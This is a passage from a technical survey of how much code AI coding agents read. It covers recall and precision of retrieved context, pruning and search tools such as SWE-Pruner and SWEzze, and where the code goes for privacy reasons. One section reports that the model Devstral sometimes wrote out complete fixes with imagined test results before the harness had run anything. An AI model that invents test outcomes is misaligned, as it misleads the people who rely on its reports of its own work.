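Suppose a fix requires reading 120 lines across four files. An agent opens ten files, including three of the four, and reads 2,000 lines, including 90 of the 120.

| Unit | Needed | Read | Needed and read | Recall | Precision | F1 |
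|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 4 | 10 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Lines | 120 | 2,000 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.045 | 0.08 |

The agent missed a quarter of what it needed, whether counted in files or in lines, but its precision was nearly seven times lower in lines than in files. If it had displayed only 300 lines of the same ten files, including the same 90 needed lines, line precision would have risen to 0.30 and file precision would have stayed the same.

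These scores don't depend on what the other 1,910 lines contain. Precision would be 0.045 whether those lines held harmless build settings or customers' addresses.

### Five agents running the same model

The researchers ran five agents with GPT-5 on a subset of 500 issues:

| Agent | Main way of finding code | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
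| mini-SWE-agent | Shell commands | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 0.472 |
| Agentless | Search by meaning, in fixed stages | 0.609 | 0.352 | 0.461 | 0.318 | 0.452 |
| SWE-agent | Special viewing tools | 0.726 | 0.537 | 0.476 | 0.228 | 0.490 |
| OpenHands | Special viewing tools | 0.733 | 0.400 | 0.472 | 0.203 | 0.490 |
| Prometheus | A graph of links within the code | 0.717 | 0.336 | 0.584 | 0.195 | 0.512 |

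Prometheus had the lowest file and line precision and the highest resolve rate. Mini-SWE-agent had by far the highest file precision but resolved fewer issues than any agent except Agentless. An agent can evidently list a lot of unneeded code and still resolve more issues than a more selective one.

This doesn't show that reading more made Prometheus better. Its lead over mini-SWE-agent is 20 issues out of 500. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to +10 percentage points for the difference, so chance could explain it. The agents also differ in how they plan, edit and test. The precision scores cover only their lists, not everything they read.

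*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on this question, from a controlled experiment that gave the same models six sets of tools with similar abilities but different designs. Adding a search tool that accepts plain-language questions increased the agents' access to relevant files by more than 11%, but also brought in more irrelevant material. Resolve rates stayed broadly similar across the six designs, so in these tests, how widely agents read had little effect on how many bugs they fixed.

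The causation can also be reversed, because a difficult bug can make an agent read more. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that every model tested usually has a point beyond which opening more files is a sign of struggle rather than success.

Wide reading helps most when an agent would otherwise miss the right code, and how often that happens depends on the projects. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,758 runs in *Coherence Collapse*. On SWE-bench Verified, the five more capable models had found and edited the right functions in 60% to 69% of their failed runs with SWE-agent and OpenHands. On a second benchmark, with projects in four languages, GPT-5 in SWE-agent did not reach enough of the right files or functions in 60% of its failed runs. A limit on reading would be riskier in projects like those.

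### Four models in the same agent

The *ContextBench* researchers also ran four models from 2025 in mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Retrieval steps per issue | Lines per step | Line recall | Line precision | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.87 | 119.29 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 0.472 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.38 | 29.74 | 0.588 | 0.374 | 0.530 |
| Devstral 2 | 22.16 | 11.98 | 0.404 | 0.485 | 0.402 |
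| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.57 | 26.29 | 0.313 | 0.529 | 0.364 |

Multiplying steps by lines per step gives roughly 700 lines per issue for GPT-5, 430 for Claude, 265 for Devstral and 200 for Gemini. Claude retrieved about 40% less than GPT-5 and resolved more issues. Devstral and Gemini retrieved even less, but their recall was much lower and they resolved fewer issues. With only four models, this is weak evidence that an agent can read less without resolving fewer issues, as long as it still retrieves the code it needs.

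Memorization may also explain Devstral's figures. The model sometimes wrote out a complete solution in a single response, including imagined test results, before the harness had run anything. The researchers suspect that its training data included some of the benchmark's issues. A model that remembers a fix can read little code without being good at choosing what to read.

### Code that agents read but don't report

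To compare the reads with the final list, the researchers calculate a usage drop:

usage drop = 1 − (needed code in the final list ÷ needed code seen at any step)

GPT-5 left out 18% of the needed code it had seen, Claude 20%, Gemini 43% and Devstral 44%. The researchers conclude that agents often find the right code and then fail to use it.

In *VulContextBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap with seven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model a repository and one code change, and asked it to decide whether the change introduced a security flaw and to cite the evidence. The models viewed 73% to 92% of the needed code but cited only 9% to 36% of it.

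The agents' file precision was 0.20 to 0.39 for everything they opened and 0.54 to 0.85 for what they cited. A score based on an agent's own list can therefore make its reading look about twice as selective as it was. For privacy and security, the relevant measure is everything the agent opened, because the provider receives all of it.

The models may have used code they didn't cite. Gemini 3.1 Pro cited 14% of the needed code and still gave the right verdict in 75% of cases. But every case contained a flaw, so a model could also score well by always assuming there was one. As with middleware.ts in the login repair, only a second run without the uncited code would show whether the model needed it.

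### Why files are a coarse unit

Permission rules usually name files, but a task rarely needs a whole file. In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, Qin and Xie (2026) collected 427 cases from real development work in 25 repositories. For example, an agent might have to find the test for a code change or the source file behind an error message. The median needed file had 515 lines. In the 287 cases with line-level labels, the median evidence was 27 lines, or 4.7% of its file.

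An agent can therefore open only the right files and still read about twenty times as much text as it needs. Search tools also ranked differently by file than by line. The search model that found the most needed files in its top 20 results came fourth when Qin and Xie scored it by lines.

They also tried giving an agent some files at the start of 45 cases, with one run for each arrangement:

| Files supplied at the start | Cases where the agent reached a needed file | Tokens supplied | Tokens read afterwards |
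|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 0 | 2,137 |
| Random unneeded files | 73% | 2,428 | 3,682 |
| Files from a combined search tool | 80% | 3,299 | 1,857 |
| The needed files | 100% | 1,781 | 1,736 |

Good starting files reduced the agent's later reading, but supplying them added more tokens than this reduction removed. Even with exactly the right files, the total rose from 2,137 tokens to 3,517. Supplying only the relevant lines might have avoided this increase, but Qin and Xie didn't test that. They also didn't ask the agents to write patches, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra tokens led to better repairs.

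In 50 other cases, the project's maintainers had traced the problem to something outside the repository, such as another company's service or a mistake by the user. Nothing in the repository was needed for the fix, so any file an agent opened would have counted against its precision. Simple cut-offs on search scores couldn't reliably identify these cases.

The number of files agents open also depends on how programmers divide their code. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared messy and tidied versions of the same projects. When tidying spread the logic across more, smaller files, agents opened more files but passed the tests about as often.

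The definition of "needed" can matter even more than the unit, so a precision score means little without it. Kim and colleagues counted only the files and functions that the accepted patch changed, an average of 1.4 files and 2.1 functions. By that definition, the file precision of everything the agents viewed was only 0.08 to 0.12. Adding the functions one call away made the needed set 11.7 times larger.

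### What a full footprint report would contain

Recall and precision require a gold context, which a team won't have for a new bug. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) uses a simpler ratio that doesn't need one, dividing the number of files an agent read or edited by the number in its final patch. In the login repair described earlier, the agent read four files and changed two, so the ratio is 2. The ratio makes it easy to spot an unusual session, but it counts every file the agent read but didn't change as excess.

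A fuller report would also cover what the agent could have read and what happened to the text afterwards. Below, *R* is the reachable set and *A* is everything the agent read:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Existing tools that record it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable set | Files that the agent's account, deny rules and sandbox let it open | None of the tools discussed here |
| Share of access used | \|*A*\| ÷ \|*R*\| | None |
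| Read set | Distinct files, blocks and lines that entered the context | *ContextBench*, for the commands it recognises |
| Unneeded share | 1 − precision | *ContextBench*, for issues with a gold context |
| Tokens sent | Each item's tokens × the number of requests that included it, added up | SyFI TraceLab, as session totals |
| Sensitive items read | Distinct passwords, personal records and confidential passages in *A*, with those outside the needed set counted separately | PrivacyPeek, as a yes or no for each test case |
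| Recipients | Every company and server that received any of the text | None |
| Retention | The longest time that any recipient or local transcript keeps it | None |

SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, contains 665,453 steps from Claude and Codex sessions. It shows how the context grows from step to step and separates new text from text the provider had already cached. Because the harness resends earlier text, the total sent can far exceed the number of distinct tokens read. The total is useful for reducing the bill, but assessing a leak depends more on which file was involved.

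The report should also state the model and its settings. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found that raising Claude Code's reasoning effort from low to extra high increased its exploring and reading actions from 14.4 to 27.1 per run. Two teams using the same agent on the same repository could therefore report very different footprints.

Several of the missing measures wouldn't require new research. A script could count the files an agent can reach by trying to open each one from inside the agent's sandbox. A company that sends all its model requests through a gateway could log which provider received each file, and its contracts specify how long each provider may keep the text. Counting sensitive items is harder because someone has to decide what is sensitive, and the secret scanners that Apiiro tried missed many ordinary passwords.

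For the worked example, suppose the agent could open 1,000 files and opened ten, one of which held 300 customer records the fix didn't need. The report would show that the agent used 1% of its access, read 2,000 lines at a precision of 0.045, and read 300 sensitive items. If the model ran on the company's own hardware and the harness deleted the transcript that evening, the report would list no outside recipients and a retention period of less than a day. With a hosted model on Anthropic's standard terms, it would list one outside recipient and a retention period of 30 days, but the same recall and precision.

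## Editing with only the relevant code: an experiment on SWE-bench Verified

To repair a bug, an agent has to find the right code and then edit it correctly. The agents in *ContextBench* did both in one run, so a failed repair could come from either step. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) removed the search step by giving the model the right files for each issue and varying only the form in which it saw them.

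### Three versions of the same files

The right files were those that the developers' accepted patch had changed. Suppose a patch changes the function `refund_total` in a file that also contains `send_receipt`. Sam-Bodden's three versions would show the model:

- **Whole files:** both functions in full
- **Edited code plus outlines:** all of `refund_total`, but only the name and inputs of `send_receipt`
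- **Edited code alone:** `refund_total`, with `send_receipt` left out

Both short versions also kept code outside any function, such as imports. An ordinary parser made the cuts without a language model, so a team could run one on its own machine and never send the removed text to a provider.

Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 71 have accepted patches that change more than one file. Sam-Bodden tested 70 of them, dropping one because its accepted patch failed in the test environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one attempt at each repair. It could correct an edit up to twice if the text it tried to replace didn't match the file, but it couldn't open other files or run tests. Sam-Bodden checked that each version contained all the lines the model would need to replace to reproduce the accepted patch.

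Sam-Bodden set the plan before collecting any data and registered one main prediction, that a model would resolve more issues when given the edited code plus outlines than when given the edited code alone. The idea was that a model editing one function benefits from knowing the structure of the program around it.

| Version | Issues resolved, out of 70 | Mean context, in tokens | Context tokens per resolved issue |
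|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 19 | 25,426 | 93,700 |
| Edited code plus outlines | 23 | 8,629 | 26,300 |
| Edited code alone | 25 | 6,876 | 19,300 |

The prediction failed. The statistical test counts only the ten issues on which the two versions gave different results. The outlines version resolved four of these, and the version with edited code alone resolved six. Ten fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 75% of the time (p = 0.75). This doesn't prove that outlines are useless, because with so few issues, a rough 95% confidence interval for their effect runs from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 6.

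The model did better with only the edited code than with whole files on seven issues and worse on one. This difference misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.07), and Sam-Bodden doesn't claim a real advantage. The reduction in text is much clearer, as the model received 73% fewer tokens with no sign that it resolved fewer issues.

### Summaries in place of code

Sam-Bodden also tested whether a description can replace source code. The test asked three questions about the behavior of each of 15 classes from three open-source Python projects. The questions came from the projects' test files, which the answering model never saw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered from the source code or from one of three substitutes, and a model from another company graded the answers.

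| What the model read | Correct answers, out of 45 | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 27 | 1,124 |
| Summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 165 |
| Summary written by a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 4 | 180 |
| Function signatures and their short documentation | 6 | 212 |

The summaries never produced a correct answer where the source code had failed. The stronger writer did no better than the small one, so the problem seems to be the short prose format, not the writing quality. A summary might describe a function with the words "checks the order and calculates the refund". Someone changing that function needs to know whether a missing postcode stops the refund or is ignored, and a short summary will usually omit this.

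The summaries were limited to 180 tokens, so longer ones might do better, and the test required answers rather than patches. Still, the result gives teams good reason not to let an agent edit code it has seen only in a short description. The main agent can use a subagent's summary to decide which file to open, but it will probably still need to read the code before changing it. For code the agent won't change, outlines had no measurable benefit in the repair test, so leaving that code out is simpler and discloses less.

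Summaries have had mixed effects in agents that work over many steps. In *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) replaced the older parts of long sessions with summaries. The share of issues resolved fell by 7.8 percentage points for one of three models and did not detectably change for the other two.

### The short versions revealed where to edit

Both short versions revealed where to edit, because they showed in full the code that the accepted patch had changed. Whole files didn't give this hint. The comparison between the two short versions is therefore fair, but edited code alone may have outperformed whole files because of the hint rather than the shorter text.

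Hints about where to edit can be valuable. When Yang and colleagues gave an agent the true edit locations, its resolution rate rose by 5.8 percentage points, although this could be chance (p = 0.065). In *Beyond Localization*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the true locations to three repair systems that normally find them themselves. Out of 300 issues, the number each system resolved rose from 84, 88 and 98 to 121, 129 and 117, respectively. Even with the locations, all three failed on more than half of the issues.

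A tool for everyday use has to decide what to cut without seeing the accepted patch. Jia, Barr and Mechtaev (2026), in *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution*, built one called SWEzze. They trained it on bugs with known fixes. For each bug, they started with the code retrieved by Agentless, a repair system with fixed stages. A search program tried different selections of this code until it found one that let a model write a working patch at least half the time. The program then removed files, functions and smaller blocks until removing any single remaining piece would make the repair fail.

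This produces an approximate set of needed code for each bug, and the set may differ for another model. Across 3,157 bugs, the fix needed about 4 of the 50 retrieved pieces on average. Definitions of data types were the most useful kind of code, and the search kept 39% of them. SWEzze is a small model trained on these examples to predict which pieces to keep, given the bug report and the suspected location.

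Jia and colleagues tested SWEzze inside Agentless on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified:

| Model writing the patch | Resolved with all retrieved code | Resolved with no supporting code | Resolved with SWEzze's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 266 | 262 | 289 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 239 | 231 | 261 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 200 | 193 | 210 |

With no supporting code, the models still had the bug report and the suspected location. Adding all the retrieved code helped them resolve only four to eight more issues. SWEzze kept about a sixth of that code, and the models resolved 17 to 30 more issues with its selection than with no supporting code.

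Some surrounding code therefore seems to help if a tool chooses it well. To fix one bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, the model needed a line inside another function that showed how the program calculates its scale. Sam-Bodden's outlines would have omitted that line because they give a function's name and inputs but not its contents. That may be why outlines added nothing in one experiment while selected code helped in the other.

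### Identical runs with different results

In a follow-up, Sam-Bodden repeated the edited-code-alone run with the same model and prompts. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was zero both times. The second run resolved 23 issues instead of 25. It failed on four issues that the first run had resolved and resolved two that the first had not, so about 9% of the 70 outcomes changed.

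The two-issue gap between the short versions is no larger than this. The version with only the edited code resolved six more issues than the version with whole files, but the two differed on only eight issues, hardly more than the six on which identical runs differed. The follow-up also added a short note on the order in which the edited functions call others. That version resolved 26 issues, compared with 23 in the new run without the note, and this difference could again easily be chance (p = 0.375).

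Other experiments found similar noise. In *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests agents on web development, 11.5% of one model's outcomes and 12.7% of another's changed between runs at temperature zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst scores for each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Small differences early in a run often led the agent to a different solution.

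SWEzze's gains over the full retrieved code were 2.0 to 4.6 points. Each condition has only one score, so any single gain could be noise. The gains are more convincing together, because SWEzze scored highest with each of the three models.

### Whether extra code makes agents worse

There is only weak evidence that irrelevant code confuses agents that work over many steps. If it did, reading less would improve their work as well as protect data.

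Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* that agents failed more often in runs that accumulated more text, though harder bugs may explain both the failures and the longer runs. They also gave two models 64,000 tokens of code, including every file the fix required, and asked for a patch in one attempt. One model resolved 7% of the issues and the other resolved none. Some of the patches failed because their line numbers were wrong, which has little to do with understanding the code. Sam-Bodden avoided this problem by having a program build each patch from the model's edits.

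Experiments that add text to an agent's prompt are more informative. *VibeMemBench* (2026) inserted a passage about dumplings, the weather and a sleeping cat. Three models' success rates fell by 3.4, 0.7 and 0.7 points, and all three changes could be due to chance. The passage was short and contained no code, so this is a mild test.

Yang and colleagues gave agents up to 1,000 lines of code that a search tool had selected as relevant. Agents that weren't given this code never opened about 80% of it, so most of it was probably unnecessary. Providing it reduced the agents' reading and searching commands by 18% to 34% in the main experiments. In a test on 217 new issues, the resolve rate didn't change, and the researchers could rule out a gain or loss of more than five percentage points. The runs with the added code cost 33% to 42% more, even when cached text cost a tenth of the normal price.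 Random code of the same length didn't reduce searching.

Misleading code can do much more damage. Zhao and colleagues added material to the prompts of repair systems that already had the true location, and counted an issue as solved if any of ten patches passed. In one set-up the results were:

| Material added to the prompt | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Relevant evidence from two other repair systems | 60% |
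| Meaningless filler of the same length | 50% |
| Evidence about a different issue in the same project | 21% |

The filler made almost no difference, so prompt length wasn't the problem. With the wrong evidence, the model returned empty patches far more often. This set-up was the most extreme of six. In the other five, wrong evidence lowered success by about 2 to 7 points compared with adding nothing.

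These systems followed fixed stages, and the prompt presented the wrong code as evidence about the bug. An agent that opens an irrelevant file on its own can decide to ignore it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against search tools that insert the wrong code than against agents that read widely. For agents that choose their own files, there is better evidence that reading less reduces cost and disclosure than that it improves patches.

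### Agents that must find the place themselves

A real agent can recover from missing code by opening another file, and it can run the tests to see whether its patch works. *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (2026) reports that telling Claude Code which files to edit raised its success rate on 511 hardware design issues from 38.6% to 39.9%. Letting it read one error log and revise its patch raised the rate to 84.0%. The log came from the benchmark's own checker and often showed the correct values, so ordinary tests would probably help less. Even so, differences between versions of the context might shrink or disappear once an agent can test and retry.

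Early reading also seems to matter when agents aren't told where to edit. In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), agents that did more of their patching in the first ten steps tended to succeed less often, with a correlation of −0.78. This compares different agents, so it doesn't show that making one agent read longer would improve it. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found that different ways of supplying a project's notes to two frontier agents didn't measurably change their success on 17 tasks, but the experiment was too small to exclude effects of several percentage points.

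Yang and colleagues came closest to testing a reading limit in an agent that does its own searching. On 178 issues where the agent could run tests, they kept only the beginning and end of any command output longer than 2,000 characters. The resolve rate fell from 63.2% to 61.2%, which could be noise, and the average run grew from 52 commands to 60. After they also trained the agent on examples of its own narrow reads, it resolved 64.9% of the issues, but its runs also became longer and cost 11% more with cheap caching. An agent that receives less text at each step may therefore compensate by taking more steps.

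Neither method chose text by its relevance to the bug or blocked whole files, and the agent used a mid-sized open model. Sam-Bodden's experiment covers one model, one programming language and only issues that require changes to several files. Sam-Bodden plans a version in which the agent works in two steps. None of these studies measured how often a frontier agent that does its own searching and can run tests fails because a rule hid a file it needed.

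## Search and pruning tools that narrow what the agent reads: SWE-Pruner and others

Without an accepted patch like the ones Sam-Bodden used, a tool has to use the programmer's request or the agent's latest question to judge which code matters. Developers have built several kinds of tools to do this, mostly to save time and money. These tools also affect how much code the agent sends to outside companies, though token savings are a poor measure of that.

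### Ways to find code without reading all of it

Suppose the agent has to find out why the shop's refunds fail when a customer has no postcode. It can search for `postcode` with a text search tool such as `grep` and get every line that contains the word. The search covers the files as they are now, but it misses a function that uses the name `zip` instead.

A semantic index finds code by meaning. A program splits the codebase into chunks, such as functions, and a model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program converts the agent's question in the same way and returns the chunks with the most similar embeddings. In an example from Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search*, a question about authentication leads to `middleware/session.ts`, even though the word "authentication" doesn't appear in that file.

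A language server uses the structure of the code to find references to a specific function. A search for uses of `refund_total` therefore leaves out comments and other functions with the same name. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) recommends language servers because a text search for a common name can return thousands of matches, and the agent has to open files to see which ones matter.

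The agent can also hand the search to a subagent. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the company Cognition trained for its code editor, Windsurf. The subagent has three turns to explore, with up to eight searches or reads in each, and a fourth to answer. It returns file names and line ranges instead of a summary, because a small, fast model's summary could mislead the main agent.

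Cognition trained the subagent to value precision over recall, using a weighted version of F1:

F<sub>0.5</sub> = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

A search with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 scores 0.67, while one with those values swapped scores 0.44. Plain F1 would give both 0.53. Pan and colleagues weighted precision more heavily than recall because they found that irrelevant code harmed the main agent more than missing code, which it could usually find with a few more searches. The experiments in the previous section only weakly support that view. On a set of difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks, the main agent completed as many with the subagent as without it, and took less time.

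The last approach lets the agent open a file as usual and removes lines before the text reaches the model.

### How SWE-Pruner filters a file

SWE-Pruner, released in January 2026, filters the code an agent reads. Wang and colleagues had found that reading took 76.1% of an agent's tokens, and they placed the filter between the agent and the shell. The agent can attach a question to any command that reads code. For example, it might send `cat refunds.py` with the question "How does the code handle a missing postcode?" The filter receives only the question and the command's output, so the question has to make sense without file names or line numbers.

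The command runs normally. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters then gives each token of the output a relevance score, *s*, and the program averages the scores in each line:

line score = (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s<sub>n</sub>*) ÷ *n*

SWE-Pruner averages the token scores in each line and keeps the lines that score above 0.5. A line whose four tokens score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 averages 0.65, so it stays. Removing individual tokens would also shorten the text, but it tends to break the code's syntax. Only 0.29% of samples still had valid syntax after pruning by LLMLingua-2, an older tool that works on tokens, compared with 87.3% when SWE-Pruner filtered functions that a search had retrieved.

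To train the filter, Wang and colleagues sampled 200,000 pieces of code from GitHub. A larger model wrote a question about each piece, based on one of nine tasks such as debugging or adding a feature, and marked the lines to keep. Another model rejected the poor examples, leaving 61,184. Training also taught the filter when neighbouring tokens belong together. SWE-Pruner therefore learned what is relevant from a model's labels, whereas SWEzze, the tool in the previous section, learned from tests of which code a working patch required.

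### What the filter saved

Wang and colleagues tested SWE-Pruner in Mini-SWE-Agent on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Filter | Rounds per issue | Issues resolved | Tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 51.0 | 353 | 911,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | On | 41.7 | 360 | 701,000 |
| GLM-4.6 | Off | 49.3 | 277 | 791,000 |
| GLM-4.6 | On | 36.6 | 283 | 488,000 |

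The filter cut token use by 23% with Claude and 38% with GLM, but a chart in the same paper shows savings of 39% and 44%, so the exact savings are uncertain. Resolve rates rose by 1.4 and 1.2 percentage points, less than the 2.2 to 6.0 points separating identical runs in Bjarnason and colleagues' study. The results give no sign that filtering prevented any repairs, but they don't show that it improved the resolve rate.

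Some of the saving may come from the filtered agent's instructions, which told it that it had one chance to edit, with no tests and no retries. In one pair of runs that Wang and colleagues examined closely, only the unfiltered agent wrote scripts to check its understanding. If that agent did not have the same instructions, the difference could explain some of its extra rounds.

The researchers tested the filter on SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about codebases, using the OpenHands agent and three Python projects. The filter cut Claude's token use by 9% to 21% and GLM's by 29% to 54%, but the paper's summary gives only GLM's range. Quality scores averaged between 8 and 9 and changed by at most 0.23. With the filter on, GLM explored more files before answering, so it took 29% to 41% more rounds even though it used fewer tokens.

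Wang and colleagues also compared SWE-Pruner with other ways of shortening text, on 50 issues. The agent resolved 62% of them without filtering and 64% with SWE-Pruner, a difference of one issue. The rate fell to 56% with summaries written by the model and to 50% when functions were retrieved by embedding. Fifty issues are too few for a firm ranking, but the result for summaries agrees with Sam-Bodden's finding that short descriptions omit details an editor needs.

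### FastCode reads names and signatures first

SWE-Pruner discards text after the agent has opened a file, whereas *FastCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) postpones opening files. It first maps the whole repository, listing every file, class and function with its signature (name and inputs), short documentation and length. The map also records which files import each other, which classes build on others and which functions call others.

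The agent explores this map with two tools. One lists folders, and the other searches the code but returns only file paths and the number of matches. A search for `DATABASE_URL` would report one match in `.env` without printing the shop's password.

In each round, the agent chooses which candidates to keep and estimates, from 0 to 100, how confident it is that they are enough. FastCode then calculates what the added code gained:

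gain = rise in confidence ÷ lines added

If 200 more lines raise the agent's confidence from 60 to 80, the gain is 0.1 points per line. The search ends when confidence is high enough, when successive additions raise it very little, or when the next addition would exceed a line budget, which is larger for harder questions and more complex repositories. The model receives the full code of the chosen pieces only after the search ends. The weak point is the confidence estimate, since the search will stop too early if the estimate is too high.

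On SWE-QA, FastCode's total score was 43.28, compared with 43.17 for Cursor and 42.08 for Claude Code, and it cost about 55% less than Cursor. However, FastCode ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, while the commercial tools ran on their default models, so the cost difference can't be attributed to the method alone. GitTaskBench, a set of practical tasks in real repositories, allows a fairer comparison because both systems used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FastCode passed 46.3% of the tasks and OpenHands passed 40.7%.

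Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the budget and confidence rules, scores on SWE-QA fell by 0.9%. Without the exploration tools as well, they fell by 4.3%, so most of the benefit seems to come from exploring the map rather than from the budget and confidence rules.

### What the agent still needs

All of these tools rank code by its relevance to a question, but what an agent needs halfway through a repair also depends on what it has already read. Suppose it has read `refund_total` and still needs the function that checks addresses and the one that logs failed refunds. Once it reads the address check, it needs only the logging function. A search about refunds may keep returning the address check because it is still highly relevant.

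Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Complement*, built a benchmark called SERBench to measure this. They stopped coding agents at 500 points during work on real issues, some before a search and others just before an edit. For each point, experts reviewed a list of what the next decision still required. Each requirement *j* has a set of acceptable pieces of unread code, *A<sub>j</sub>*, and a minimum number of them, *q<sub>j</sub>*. If *P* is the set of pieces that a search tool returns, the result is complete only if

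|*P* ∩ *A<sub>j</sub>*| ≥ *q<sub>j</sub>* for every *j*

Code the agent has already read takes up space in *P* but satisfies no requirement. In the main test, each tool picks from 20 to 120 candidates that always include a complete set. The strongest existing tool paired Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which finds candidates, with Qwen3-Reranker-8B, which reorders them. Feng and colleagues' system, MSS-Complement, uses language models to choose the pieces as a group.

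| Points in the test | Complete within five pieces, Qwen3 pair | Complete within five pieces, MSS-Complement |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement (216) | 78.7% | 86.1% |
| Three or more requirements (149) | 36.2% | 50.3% |
| All (500) | 61.4% | 73.0% |

If the Qwen3 pair had an independent 78.7% chance of meeting each requirement, it would meet three requirements 49% of the time. It did worse, perhaps because all the requirements compete for the same five places and some points had more than three requirements.

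In a pilot with 21 points, telling the search tool what the agent had done so far made it return more code the agent had already read. Such code filled 18% of the top ten results when the query was only the bug report, and 53% when the query also described the agent's progress. The share rose because the description resembled the code it was based on.

The tools did much worse when they had to search whole repositories. MSS-Complement found a complete set for 38.8% of 500 points, and the Qwen3 pair found one for 33.8%. For a third of the points, even the top 1,000 results of a keyword search didn't contain a complete set.

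Feng and colleagues gave two models everything they needed for 52 repair decisions, then replaced one required piece with other code. The share of correct choices about where to edit fell by 11 to 12 percentage points. In 23 full repairs, agents passed the tests for the bug in 11 cases with complete evidence and in eight with one requirement removed, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

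MSS-Complement saves the agent's context by using tokens in separate model calls. It returned about 3,700 tokens of code per decision, but the three model calls that selected this code used 41,500 tokens. Those calls read excerpts from many candidates that the agent never receives. If another company hosts the models, that company receives the excerpts.

### What makers of coding agents chose

The companies that build coding agents have disagreed about whether to index code by meaning. Early versions of Claude Code had such an index, but Anthropic dropped it because letting the agent search worked better, according to Boris Cherny. An engineer at Cline, another coding agent, took the same position in jxnl.co's *Why I stopped using RAG for coding agents and you should too* (2025). (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching text for a model, here through embeddings.)

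Anthropic argues that an index goes out of date in a busy codebase and may return a function that the team renamed two weeks earlier. It concedes that searching works best when the agent has some idea where to look, and that a vague search across a billion lines would fill the context before the agent started work. Anthropic published no measurements with this argument.

Cursor first invested in an index. In November 2025 it reported that agents answered questions about a codebase 12.5% more accurately with both semantic and text search than with text search alone. The effect in daily use was much smaller. ZenML's *Enhancing AI coding agent performance with custom semantic search* (2025) reports that users kept 0.3% more agent-written code overall and 2.6% more in large codebases.

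Cursor then removed semantic search from its documentation on 8 July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). In the Cursor forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, Alphayellowcat asked whether the company was giving up a main advantage. Cursor's staff replied that models had become so good at text search that the semantic index no longer helped meaningfully. Another user objected that a text search needs a word to start from, which is a problem in projects with inconsistent names. The staff answered that the agent now tries several likely words at once.

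GitHub announced semantic code search for its Copilot coding agent in March 2026. *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* reported that tasks took 2% less time, with no change in quality. GitLab's *Semantic Code Search* describes a similar tool for GitLab's agents.

*Benchmarking semantic code retrieval on Claude Code* (Rogut, 2026) compared three set-ups of Claude Code on 50 tasks from ContextBench. Rogut works for turbopuffer, which sells the kind of database a semantic index uses. Unmodified Claude Code had a file precision of 65%. Precision rose to 87% with a semantic index and a limit of 50 lines per read, but the read limit alone accounted for a good part of the gain. The unmodified agent had the highest file recall, so the more selective set-ups missed more of the needed files.

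### Where the unselected code goes

These measured effects on agents' work are small. The choice of tool can matter more for confidentiality, because every tool has to process code in order to leave it out:

| Tool | What processes the code | Where the code goes |
|---|---|---|
| `grep` or a local language server | An ordinary program | It stays on the machine |
| Cursor's current text index | A program in the editor | It stays on the machine, with the index in the project's `.git` folder |
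| Cursor's former semantic index | Cursor's servers | The servers held the text in memory during indexing and stored the embeddings |
| GitLab's semantic index | An embedding model | To a Google service by default, or to a model the customer hosts |
| Cognition's search subagent | Models served with Cerebras, a hosting company | Whatever the subagent reads leaves the machine |
| SWE-Pruner | A small model | It stays on the machine, if the filter runs there as in the published settings |

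Embeddings aren't readable text, but researchers have sometimes reconstructed text from them. Cursor acknowledged on its security page, as quoted by Willison (2025), that someone who broke into its database could "learn things about the indexed codebases." A shared index may also contain files that some team members aren't allowed to see. Rogut explains that Cursor handled this by leaving out results from any file that a user's machine couldn't prove it already had.

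A semantic index doesn't have to leave the machine. *Semble*, an open-source search tool, builds one on an ordinary processor with no outside service.

### Retrieval filters and access boundaries

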